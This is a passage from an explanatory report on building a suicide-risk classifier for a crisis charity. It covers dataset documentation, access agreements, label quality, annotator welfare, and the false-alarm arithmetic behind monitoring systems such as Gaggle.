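> The model learned from English posts on an open forum, written for other users, and from a small number of crisis chats whose authors agreed to this use. A public notice let forum authors opt out, but they did not consent individually. Trained annotators graded the posts and counsellors graded the chats. All chat authors said they were 18 or over, but we know little about the forum authors' ages or backgrounds.

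### Evidence that datasheets help

The best direct test of datasheets is Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment. (She is not the danah boyd who sat on Crisis Text Line's board.) Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset that was ethically problematic by design, and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a problem. The 11 who also got a datasheet opened and used it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

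This is encouraging, but the study was small and the engineers knew that a researcher was listening. It also measured whether they noticed problems, and an engineer can notice that a dataset contains suicidal posts and train on it anyway. Boyd's engineers also had a completed datasheet, which engineers often lack outside an experiment.

In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed all 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter form of datasheet, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing machine-learning datasets. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards filled in every section that the site suggests, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may improve a card once people start asking questions. But even the cards for popular datasets devoted only 2.1% of their text to the section on considerations for using the data,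 where warnings about bias and harm belong. Most mental-health datasets are small and specialised, so their cards probably resemble those of datasets with few or no downloads more than those of popular ones.

Datasets are also shared without their terms of use. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. Someone who uploads a new copy of a restricted dataset can unintentionally leave out its terms.

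In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) raise a problem that a complete datasheet would not solve. They studied a community of researchers who compete each year to detect mental illness in text, and examined three of its training datasets. They gave the community and the datasets pseudonyms to criticise common practice rather than individuals. The first dataset holds more than 10,000 essays by schoolchildren, from a survey that followed them from the 1950s until they were in their fifties. It is used to predict the writers' psychological health when they wrote the essays and later in life. The second holds 1.5 million posts by 10,000 Reddit users and is used to grade suicide risk. The third holds about 3,000 tweets from each of 600 people and is used to distinguish depression from post-traumatic stress disorder.

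Many of these researchers had personal reasons for wanting to help. Mathur and colleagues argue that the researchers still focused so narrowly on finding patterns of illness that they left out the social side of people's lives and risked treating ordinary experience as a symptom.

Even with a perfect datasheet, the essay dataset would still have turned children's homework into material for psychiatric forecasts the children had never heard of. The datasheet's motivation section covers the makers' purpose, but not whether that purpose makes sense to the people in the data.

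Mathur and colleagues interpreted the practices of one community and did not measure harm, so their study doesn't show that datasheets are useless. It does suggest adding a question to the datasheet about which people with experience of the condition the makers consulted and what they changed as a result. The charity can answer this easily, since it already needs people who have used its service to test the consent page.

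### What access agreements say

Under controlled access, a dataset's makers share it only with people they have checked, usually after those people sign a data use agreement. The agreement for the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) has been widely copied. Andrew Yates, Arman Cohan and Nazli Goharian released the dataset in 2017, with posts from about 9,000 Reddit users who had said they had a diagnosis of depression and more than 100,000 who had not.

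In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) modelled the terms of access for their dataset, ReddiSupp, on RSDD's. ReddiSupp pairs 798 posts by people in distress with what each person had posted over the previous year. Researchers who want the dataset have to email its makers, who check their institution and purpose before sending the agreement. The table compares ReddiSupp's terms with those of the two Chinese suicide datasets.

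| Dataset | Who can apply | What they must supply | What they promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReddiSupp | Researchers whose institution and purpose the makers verify | A signed agreement | Not to contact authors, try to identify them, link them to outside information, or share any of the data, including excerpts |
| SuiChat-CN | Accredited research institutions in mental health and suicide prevention | A reasonable request | Responsible use, non-disclosure and ethical handling |
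| PsySUICIDE | Non-profit academic and research institutions; companies need a separate licence | Identity document, proof of work, reason for the request, ethics board approval, written approval from the institution's research office | Non-disclosure and no sharing |

ReddiSupp has the clearest promises, because a researcher can tell which acts would break them. PsySUICIDE has the most thorough checks on applicants. SuiChat-CN's conditions are the vaguest, and Wang and colleagues don't explain who does the accrediting. As the papers describe them, none of the three agreements sets a date for deleting the data or requires recipients to remove a post when its author asks.

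None of them deals clearly with outside AI services either. Han and colleagues used OpenAI models to select relevant posts from each person's history and to judge the results. Repeating that evaluation would mean sending the posts to OpenAI, which ReddiSupp's ban on sharing seems to forbid. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 language models on SuiChat-CN, some of them through the developers' cloud services, so several companies received text that most researchers can't obtain.

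In 2023, PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC hospital records, told its users that sending the records to a service such as ChatGPT breaks its agreement. Every agreement for mental-health text should be equally plain about such services.

Conditions can also be lost when someone builds a new dataset from old ones. *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 counselling cases from four datasets to test software that plays a therapy client. One dataset has an open licence, one is in the public domain according to its makers, one has no separate licence for its data, and one requires approval. Xiao and colleagues apply each dataset's terms to the cases taken from it. Anyone who wants cases from the approval-only dataset must first get approval from its makers and send proof, such as a screenshot.

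This is the right rule, though a screenshot is easy to fake. Permission to use data also does not replace ethics review, and Xiao and colleagues state that they had neither ethics approval nor a formal exemption.

### Releasing post numbers without text

Some researchers publish only the ID numbers of the posts they studied, and other teams use those numbers to request the text from the platform. Twitter's rules made this the usual way to share tweets. Its main advantage is that each new copy leaves out posts that users have since deleted, because the platform no longer returns them.

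The loss of deleted tweets seems tolerable for research. In a 2018 study, Arkaitz Zubiaga re-collected 30 Twitter datasets using the IDs of 147 million tweets up to four years old. More tweets were missing from older datasets, but the remaining text was largely representative of the original collection. That may be less true of suicidal posts, since people could be more likely to delete what they wrote when they were most distressed.

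For mental-health text, sharing post IDs is often more dangerous than sharing the text, because an ID leads to the live post, the username and everything else on the account. Including labels in the same file would increase the risk, and the team that studied parents' and teenagers' posts about AI companions did not release its labels. Sharing IDs also depends on the platform. Since 2024 Reddit has required a formal agreement for access to its data, so a team without one may be unable to use a list of Reddit IDs.

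The charity's partners should not release IDs. A researcher who wants to check their results can work on the university's computers instead.

### What enforces the terms

The people who wrote the text don't sign the data use agreement, so they usually can't sue if a recipient breaks it. The dataset's makers could sue, but they would first have to discover the breach and then show what they had lost. Han and colleagues describe no monitoring or penalties, so a researcher who looked up a ReddiSupp writer out of curiosity would almost certainly face no consequences.

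Agreements still help because they tell honest researchers what not to do, and carelessness is probably a more common problem than malice. They have more force when the researcher's institution also signs, because the researcher then risks discipline at work. That is the best reason to copy PsySUICIDE's requirement for approval from the research office.

US health privacy law lets a hospital share a "limited data set", which leaves out names but may keep dates and towns, if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. If the hospital learns that the recipient keeps breaking the agreement and can't stop it, the hospital must cut off the data and report the problem to the US health department. The law doesn't cover forum posts.

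Keeping the data in one place works better than relying on promises. In a data enclave, researchers log in to a secure computer, run their analysis there and take away only results that staff have checked. The organisers of a 2021 research competition on predicting suicide attempts used an enclave run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, because the posts came from people who had donated them for suicide research. An enclave makes large-scale copying much harder and records who did what. But it costs money and slows the work, and researchers can still remember the stories they read.

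Controlled access shuts out some people who have a good reason to see the data. Mathur and colleagues obtained all three of their datasets even though they meant to criticise the field, but they had academic credentials and ethics approval. For two of the datasets, they also had to correspond with the makers and sign agreements. Someone who suspected that their own tweets were in the Twitter dataset would have had neither credentials nor approval. Makers should therefore let people without an academic post ask whether the data include their own words. They should reply only to the account that wrote the post, because telling anyone else would expose the author.

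### Deleted posts, old copies and withdrawn datasets

A dataset can keep a post for years after its author deletes it, probably expecting it to disappear. ReddiSupp's posts date from 2020 to 2022 and came through Pushshift, an archive that copied Reddit posts soon after they appeared and could keep them after their authors deleted them. The agreement forbids recipients from contacting those authors, which protects them from unwanted messages but also means no recipient can ask whether they still agree.

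Dataset makers can handle deletions if they know who has copies. They need a register of recipients, numbered versions of the dataset, and a clause that requires recipients to replace an old version when a new one comes out. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases someone's data to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and an organisation without a register would struggle to do this.

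Withdrawing a dataset is hard once people have copied it. In 2019, after criticism over privacy and surveillance, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained video footage of people on its campus. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan later examined about 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one. They found that copies and modified versions of the withdrawn datasets were still available and that researchers had kept using them. Neither dataset involved mental health, but text files are much smaller than photographs and video, so they are even easier to pass on.

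RealCBT, a more recent case, is a set of transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from public videos. Li and colleagues matched the length and form of speech in LONGCOUNSEL-8 to these transcripts and used them as the real excerpts in their test with the GPT-5.4 judge. They write in their 2026 paper that they used the transcripts "while they were publicly available". By 4 August 2026 the project's public repository no longer offered the raw transcripts. The repository lists no licence, and Li and colleagues give no reason for the removal.

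The reason the RealCBT transcripts were removed matters to everyone who still has a copy. If a client in one of the videos objected, they should delete the transcripts. If the makers were worried about copyright, deletion may depend on local law, and if they were only reorganising their files, nobody needs to do anything. Without an explanation, cautious researchers will stop using the transcripts and others will carry on. Li and colleagues have sensibly not republished any of the text, but other teams can no longer get the transcripts from the repository to repeat the comparison. Every synthetic session in LONGCOUNSEL-8 still follows RealCBT's patterns of speech.

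In 2022, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues proposed a procedure for withdrawing datasets. A dataset's makers would publish their reasons, a plan for carrying out the withdrawal and limiting its side effects, and a way to appeal, then keep a public record that the dataset is no longer in use. The datasheet is a natural place for this information, so it should have a permanent web address and stay online after the data are withdrawn.

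The university team can make withdrawal much simpler by never sending out copies of the posts. If outside researchers work only on the team's computers, the team can withdraw the posts by closing one folder. The charity would still be running a model trained on the posts, so the team would then have to tell the charity and agree a date for rebuilding the model.

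## What a distress label measures

A label is the category that someone assigns to a text and a model learns to predict. The charity's counsellors have already graded the chats, but annotators still have to grade the project's 20,000 forum posts. If the labels are systematically wrong, the model learns the mistake, and testing it on more texts labelled the same way won't reveal the error.

### Where labels come from

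| Source of the label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forum membership | The person posts in, or follows, a place about a condition | Relatives, clinicians and campaigners do too |
| Self-reported diagnosis | The person wrote that they had a diagnosis | It may be old, mistaken or untrue, and many ill people never mention one |
| Crowd workers | How the text strikes untrained readers | They may miss clinical signs or misjudge tone |
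| Clinicians using the Columbia scale | What a trained reader infers from the text | They can't ask the author the scale's questions |
| Billing codes | What the hospital entered for a stay | They miss most suicidal thinking |
| Clinical notes | What a clinician heard, judged and wrote down | Patients may not disclose, and clinicians ask in different ways |

Forum membership and self-reported diagnosis are proxies for a clinical assessment that nobody made. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes how the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset was built. The dataset's makers searched for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression", collected those users' posting histories, and added a comparison group of similarly active users from communities unrelated to mental health. Some of the comparison group almost certainly had depression too.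 The statements are also imperfect evidence. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, note that people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

The Columbia scale, which clinicians use to grade posts, would class someone as having suicidal thoughts if they described their own past struggle with such thoughts to encourage another user. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a "Supportive" category.

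### Social-media labels and diagnosed patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested three of these proxies by training a model on each to recognise people with schizophrenia from their tweets. The first model learned from followers of a support organisation's account, the second from people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, and the third from people whose statements two psychiatrists had judged genuine. A fourth model learned from 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers, all of whom had donated their social media archives. The team then tested all four models on another 20 patients and nine healthy people.

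The ranking scores below show how often a model placed a person with the label above a person without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Label used in training | Ranking score on its own kind of data | Ranking score on the 29 people | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
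| Self-report that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best on its own data performed worst on patients. It had learned the vocabulary of people who discuss mental health in public, so it flagged a healthy person who joked about being mentally ill. The model trained on statements checked by psychiatrists missed a patient who mostly posted about travel and hobbies.

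The test was very small, with only 29 people, and the change of platform may explain some of the failure. The proxy labels came from Twitter, but 99% of the posts in the clinical dataset came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues treated the two platforms as equivalent because the similarity in wording was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. Yet they later took a similarity of 0.907 as a sign that the followers' language had drifted from the patients'. The two calculations differ in detail, but it's hard to accept that 0.84 shows equivalence if 0.907 shows a difference.

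Later work supports the general worry, though none of these three studies checked its labels against a clinical interview. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a symptom classifier that had scored about 0.9 out of 1 on its own test data gave confident symptom scores to sports banter. Its training data contained only sentences with a symptom, and no ordinary conversation. In *CNSocialDepress* (2025), Chinese social media users were originally labelled as depressed based on self-reported diagnoses. Some users' labels changed after annotators reread their posts without seeing the original labels. *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) compares several proxies for improvement and finds only moderate agreement among them.

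De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, repeats the 2019 team's recommendation of voluntarily donated datasets with clinical information attached. That would be the best solution, but it's slow and expensive. Shani and Stade suggest that teams who can't manage it at least move one step up from the measure they had planned to use.

### Hospital notes and "Before the Labels"

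Hospital records seem to offer firmer evidence, because a clinician has met the patient. Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022) built *ScAN*, a dataset of suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts, from the records of a Boston hospital. They selected 697 stays, by 669 patients, that had diagnosis codes for suicide or overdose. One trained annotator read the 12,759 notes from those stays and marked 19,690 relevant passages. A senior physician independently annotated 330 of the notes, or 2.6%. The two agreed on every stay in that sample and on about 85% of the sentences, and the annotator corrected the rest after discussion.

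Selecting hospital stays by code misses many patients. Rawat and colleagues cite a study in which codes captured only 3% of episodes of suicidal thinking, and 19% of patients whose notes described a suicide attempt had a matching code.

In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) searched 15,585 of ScAN's marked passages, with the surrounding text, for words that signal negation, uncertainty or past history. Of the 897 passages labelled as present suicidal thinking, 27.8% had a marker of past history, such as "previous", "history of" or "ago".

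The 27.8% figure probably overestimates how many passages describe the past. The search counts a word anywhere within three sentences, so it would include a patient who "took the tablets two hours ago". A second program, which checks whether the word applies to the marked passage, found a reference to the past in 12.5%. Such a reference doesn't make the label wrong, because someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts may also be having them today. The evidence is stronger for 770 passages coded as attempts without further detail. Even the stricter program found a reference to the past in half of those, and a model trained on them may treat an attempt from ten years ago like one from last night.

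The annotator marked self-harm as "unsure" when the notes didn't establish whether it was a suicide attempt, and as "negative" when they established that it wasn't, as with an accidental overdose. There were 2,738 unsure passages and only 170 negative ones. Rawat and colleagues merged the two categories when they trained their model, because negatives were too rare to learn from and their experts said that hospitals generally discharge both groups. About 94% of the merged category is uncertain cases, and the model can't learn to tell an accident from an unresolved case. Discharge is also a poor guide to whether someone was in danger. The dataset keeps the categories separate, so other teams don't have to merge them.

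Garg and colleagues trained no classifier, so they don't know whether any of this causes errors. They predict that models will flag old episodes as current and handle ambiguous cases badly, and other researchers could test both predictions fairly easily. Garg and colleagues studied only one dataset from one hospital, and describe its makers' decisions as reasonable given the constraints.

### Agreement between annotators

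The 85% agreement in ScAN is hard to interpret, because two people can agree often by chance when most texts belong in one category. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each call 90% of posts low risk, they would agree on 82% of posts by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

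Clear instructions help annotators agree. When three psychology graduate students labelled 300 samples for SuiChat-CN, the dataset of Chinese group chats about suicide, Wang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.57. It rose to 0.73 after three rounds of changes to the guidelines, and was between 0.84 and 0.88 in later checks. The team discarded texts on which the annotators couldn't reach a consensus, so the remaining data is easier to label than real conversations. Seventeen language models that labelled other texts from the same project reached a kappa of only 0.42, and the team dropped the 36% of texts on which too few models agreed.

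Annotators' training also affects how consistently they label posts. In 2018 Han-Chin Shing and colleagues asked clinicians and crowd workers to grade suicide risk from Reddit posts. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement was about 0.81 among the clinicians and about 0.55 among the crowd workers.

People can agree closely on a label that measures the wrong thing. In *The Topology of Recovery*, two researchers developed a list of phrases such as "I'm feeling better" to identify users who had improved, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. When volunteers read 200 users' posts in sequence and judged whether each user had improved, their judgements matched the phrase labels at a kappa of only 0.52.

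Experts may also disagree in ways that better instructions won't fix. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three US-trained psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses on mental health, and their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to principled disagreement about what a good response is. That may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't rule out that individual raters were inconsistent. Deciding whether a message mentions a plan probably leaves less room for opinion than judging a reply.

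### Choosing what to predict

Even accurate labels may describe something that isn't useful to predict. Hansen, Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*, tested this with recordings of 420 Danish adults describing short animations. Of these, 67 had depression, 106 had schizophrenia, 46 were autistic, and the rest were matched controls. The researchers reported their results as F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

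F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. It ignores the non-cases that a model correctly identifies, so it depends heavily on the proportion of cases in the test. In Ernala and colleagues' test of 20 patients and nine healthy people, a program that called everyone a patient would score 0.82. The model trained on clinical diagnoses, clearly the best of the four, scored 0.80.

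When a model only had to separate people with one diagnosis from matched controls, the best F1 scores were 0.92 for depression, 0.83 for schizophrenia and 0.75 for autism. When it had to choose between all three diagnoses and no diagnosis, the leading models averaged an F1 of 0.38 to 0.57 across the groups. (A later paper by some of the same researchers gives the top of this range as 0.5, which is slightly too low.) Of the three diagnoses, the models identified depression best, with an F1 of 0.57 to 0.75.

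Some of this drop is unsurprising, since choosing between four options is harder than choosing between two. The test set was also small, with six people for each diagnosis and 18 controls. Still, the most likely explanation is that the simpler models had mostly learned signs that several conditions share. For example, both depression and schizophrenia can flatten the pitch of someone's voice. This matters because clinicians rarely need help telling a depressed person from someone with no symptoms.

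In *Introducing ELLIPS*, a set of ethical questions for this kind of research, Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing what to predict is an ethical decision. They say researchers have too often predicted whatever they had data for, and that clinicians would find symptom scores more useful than a predicted diagnosis. Shani and Stade similarly argue for severity scales over yes-or-no labels, since two people with major depression may not share a single symptom. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked individual sentences in Reddit posts for the nine symptoms of depression in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, so a clinician can see which sentences led to a label.

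Crisis line counsellors need to know who can't wait, and they can learn little about that from a diagnosis. Someone with no mental illness may be in immediate danger after a bereavement, while someone with long-standing depression may want to talk about work.

### Looking after the annotators

Reading thousands of suicidal posts can harm the reader. Some evidence comes from content moderation, where people read and watch disturbing material all day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

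Recent papers on suicide datasets differ widely in the annotator protections they describe. The PsySUICIDE team gave enough detail about pay and counsellor interviews for others to copy their approach. Wang and colleagues write only that they told annotators the material was sensitive and used "safeguards" to reduce the burden, which is too vague for others to copy or check.

The university team should plan the workload first. If two people grade each of the 20,000 posts and each reading takes a minute, the job takes about 670 hours. Four annotators who read for no more than two hours a day would need about four months. The team should tell applicants exactly what they will read, and let annotators skip any post, or leave, without giving a reason. It should pay them for breaks and for regular sessions with a counsellor who has no say over their contracts. Hourly pay is better than pay per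 post, which rewards rushing and skipping breaks.

### Labels for the charity's project

The label should describe the most serious suicidal thinking or behaviour in the text, because that is what the Columbia scale measures and it is closer to urgency than a diagnosis. For each forum post, annotators should record:

1. the Columbia grade, from no suicidal thoughts to a specific plan with intent
2. whether the thoughts are current, past or of unclear date
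3. whether they are the author's own or somebody else's
4. "can't tell", where the text doesn't support a grade

The second and third fields account for the old episodes in ScAN and the supportive posts on Reddit. The team should never merge "can't tell" with low risk. Moving an ambiguous message up the queue makes more sense, since a counsellor can resolve the doubt by asking.

Psychology graduates trained in the scale can grade the posts separately. A senior clinician should settle their disagreements and keep the difficult posts in the dataset. If kappa on the first 300 posts is below about 0.7, the team should rewrite the guidelines before continuing.

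A counsellor's grade at the end of a chat may reflect how the texter was doing by then. Someone who arrived with a plan and left feeling safer might have a low grade, and a model trained on that grade would learn to put similar people further down the queue. Two researchers should therefore regrade all 300 or so chats for the most serious risk at any point, using the same four fields, and compare the results with the counsellors' grades. Both must be researchers named for the project, because the consent page doesn't allow the forum annotators to read chats.

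The model will also have less information than the people who graded the chats, because it has to rank a conversation from its opening messages. Wang and colleagues found that language models recognised few of the suicide attempts in group chats until they could see most of the conversation. The team should train and test on the opening messages alone, and keep some chats out of training for the final test. A good score on forum posts would be weak evidence that the model works for the charity's own texters.

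The labelling entry in the datasheet could then read:

Grades describe what readers found in the text. They are not diagnoses, and nobody checked them with the people who wrote the posts and chats. Two trained annotators graded each forum post on the Columbia scale without seeing each other's grades, and a clinician settled disagreements. Two researchers graded each chat in the same way, for the most serious risk at any point. The counsellors' original grades are in a separate column. "Can't tell" is a separate category and does not mean low risk. No language model assigned or suggested any grade. We report kappa for each category, calculated from the grades given before any discussion. Annotators read for at most two hours a day and had paid sessions with an independent counsellor.

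## False alarms, missed cases and unequal errors

After training a model on the graded posts and chats, the team can test it on texts kept out of training and count the missed cases and false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity give the rates of these mistakes, but a counsellor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that this person is in danger. That probability depends heavily on the base rate, so the same model can work well at the charity and badly on the company's chat product.

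### How often a flag is right

Suppose a service handles N conversations and a share p of them come from people at risk. Then:

true flags = N × p × sensitivity

false flags = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels:

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

This example assumes that the project's model has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, both better than the Utah model's 0.62 and 0.93. It also assumes that 10% of the charity's conversations come from people at risk, somewhat less than at SafeUT. For the general chat product, the assumed share is 0.1%, which is between OpenAI's 2025 estimates for weekly users and for messages.

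| | Counselling charity | General chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| From people at risk | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 850 | 850 |
| Missed | 150 | 150 |
| From people not at risk | 9,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 49,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 1.7% |

The model catches 850 people at risk and misses 150 at both the charity and the chat product. It also wrongly flags 5% of the people who are not at risk. That is 450 of 9,000 people at the charity, which is manageable, but almost 50,000 of 999,000 on the chat product. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the chat product's 50,800 flags would need about 1,700 hours, and would find someone at risk roughly once in every 60 flags.

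The same calculation is quicker with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 17 here. At the charity, the odds rise from 1:9 to 17:9. On the chat product, they rise from 1:999 to 17:999, so a flagged person is still very probably not at risk. For 65% of flagged people to be at risk, as at the charity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.955% on the chat product at the same sensitivity.

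Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, does not reveal this problem. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate on the chat product and miss all 1,000 people. Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, tested 33 models and reported accuracies of up to 85% on some datasets for detecting a disorder from a post. A company can't work out from that figure how many of its flags would be right.

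False alarms also add up for people who use a service often. If the errors were independent, someone with 50 ordinary conversations in a year would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice errors probably cluster, because a person who jokes darkly or writes crime fiction will trigger false alarms repeatedly, while most users never will.

### Moving the threshold

The model scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold the team chooses. As the table below shows, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more people at risk. The strict and loose rows are calculated from the original figures, assuming that the scores of people at risk and of everyone else form two bell curves of equal width.

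| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, charity | PPV, charity | False alarms, chat product | PPV, chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.64 | 0.99 | 360 | 90 | 88% | 9,990 | 6.0% |
| Original | 0.85 | 0.95 | 150 | 450 | 65% | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.85 | 50 | 1,350 | 41% | 149,850 | 0.6% |

If a false alarm only means that a counsellor opens a conversation early, the loose threshold may well be best for the charity. None of the three thresholds works well for the chat product. Even the strict one misses more than a third of the people at risk, and 94% of those it flags are not at risk.

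A team can choose a cut-off by deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If a missed case is R times as bad, the team should flag anyone whose probability of being at risk is above 1 / (1 + R). With R = 20, the cut-off is about 5%. Crisis Message Detector-1, the telehealth system, flags messages above 1%, which corresponds to treating a missed crisis as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

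The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Real crises were far more common in that detector's training set than in the messages it later analysed. A model trained on such data overstates the probability of a crisis unless its makers correct for the difference. The charity will have the same problem if it trains its model on posts from a suicide forum.

A prompted language model may have no numerical threshold, but the wording of its instructions can have the same effect. In *Beyond the Flag*, a prompt that told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level when in doubt raised its F1 for separating high-severity from low-severity posts from 0.776 to 0.818. A team that edits such an instruction changes how many people it will miss, and should measure both false alarms and missed cases again afterwards.

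At the charity, the model ranks the queue and every texter eventually gets a reply. The number of counsellors on shift sets the threshold for who gets a prompt reply, and a missed case is a person who waits behind 450 people in less danger. This error does no harm on a quiet night but could be fatal on a busy one.

### What each error costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it, and at worst the police become involved. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke to classmates set off Gaggle, software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of danger. Her mother says police arrested and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. The case concerned a supposed threat to others,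 but the same software also looks for signs of self-harm.

In Polk County, Florida, officers said at public meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. The figures don't show how many of those 72 young people were in danger. A correct flag may or may not lead to help, but a child who was never suicidal is only harmed by being taken away.

A false alarm can also expose someone to family or an employer. A parent who receives an alert learns of a possible illness whether or not the model was right, and the accompanying text may reveal more. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites a Center for Democracy & Technology report in which school monitoring led to unwanted disclosures about students' sexuality.

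The third harm is lost trust. People who learn that certain words bring an unwanted response may stop using them, even with someone who could help. *Beyond the Flag* uses this argument to support a proportionate response, but does not measure how many people stop. Twitter users raised the same objection to Samaritans Radar.

A missed case can end in a death. On a chat product, a missed case means that someone with a suicide plan gets an ordinary reply, and nobody may ever find out. A wrongly flagged student can complain, sue or talk to a reporter, so an organisation that relies on complaints alone will hear about a larger share of its false alarms than of its missed cases.

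To find missed cases, someone has to read conversations that the model did not flag. With the worked example's original threshold, the charity would have 8,700 unflagged conversations, of which 150 come from people at risk. A random sample of 580 should turn up about ten of them. On the chat product, a reader would have to go through more than 6,300 unflagged conversations to find one missed case. The charity avoids this extra reading because its counsellors already grade every chat.

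Sending police to everyone the model flags on the chat product would mean 59 unneeded visits for every needed one. Even though a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, this would make sense only if police visits reliably helped and unwanted ones did almost no harm. The company could reasonably show a crisis line's number to everyone flagged, because a person who doesn't need it loses very little.

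### School monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas

The best public count of false alarms comes from the Lawrence school district, which was reluctant to release its records. The district began using Gaggle in November 2023, and within weeks the software had sent administrators nearly 190 alerts, many of them outside school hours, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*.

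The Associated Press obtained data on a later ten-month period through a public records request. Gaggle raised more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. Lurye reports that one student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and that officials summoned a photography class because the software had wrongly detected nudity.

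A little over a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention, which is much better than 1.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The alerts covered violence and other dangers as well as suicide, and an alert that an official takes seriously need not concern a child at risk. Some companies also have staff filter alerts before a school sees them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that ten reported flagging with AI and six reported a human review team.

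School officials in Lawrence say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That may be true, and it is a serious argument for keeping it. But nobody has published how many students in danger wrote something on a school account without triggering an alert, which parents would also need to know. Companies rarely release even their false-alarm rates, and O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether monitoring works.

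Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to privacy and a free press. The district asked the court to dismiss the case partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith reported in the Kansas Reflector (*School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*) that the district did not tell the court it had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product. The district says it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act.

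Student journalists then requested records about the switch and waited months for them. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had violated the state's open records law. On 1 June she ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and must pay the students' legal costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026), which came to more than $113,000 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The court has scheduled a jury trial on the monitoring itself for January 2027.

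The ruling on the records matters for measuring error rates, because the Associated Press could count Lawrence's false alarms only by asking for the district's own data. A private company that scans its users' chats has no equivalent duty to answer such requests. If the charity lets a company use its model, the contract should require the company to publish how many flags the model raises and how many of them reviewers confirm.

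### Messages that models overlook

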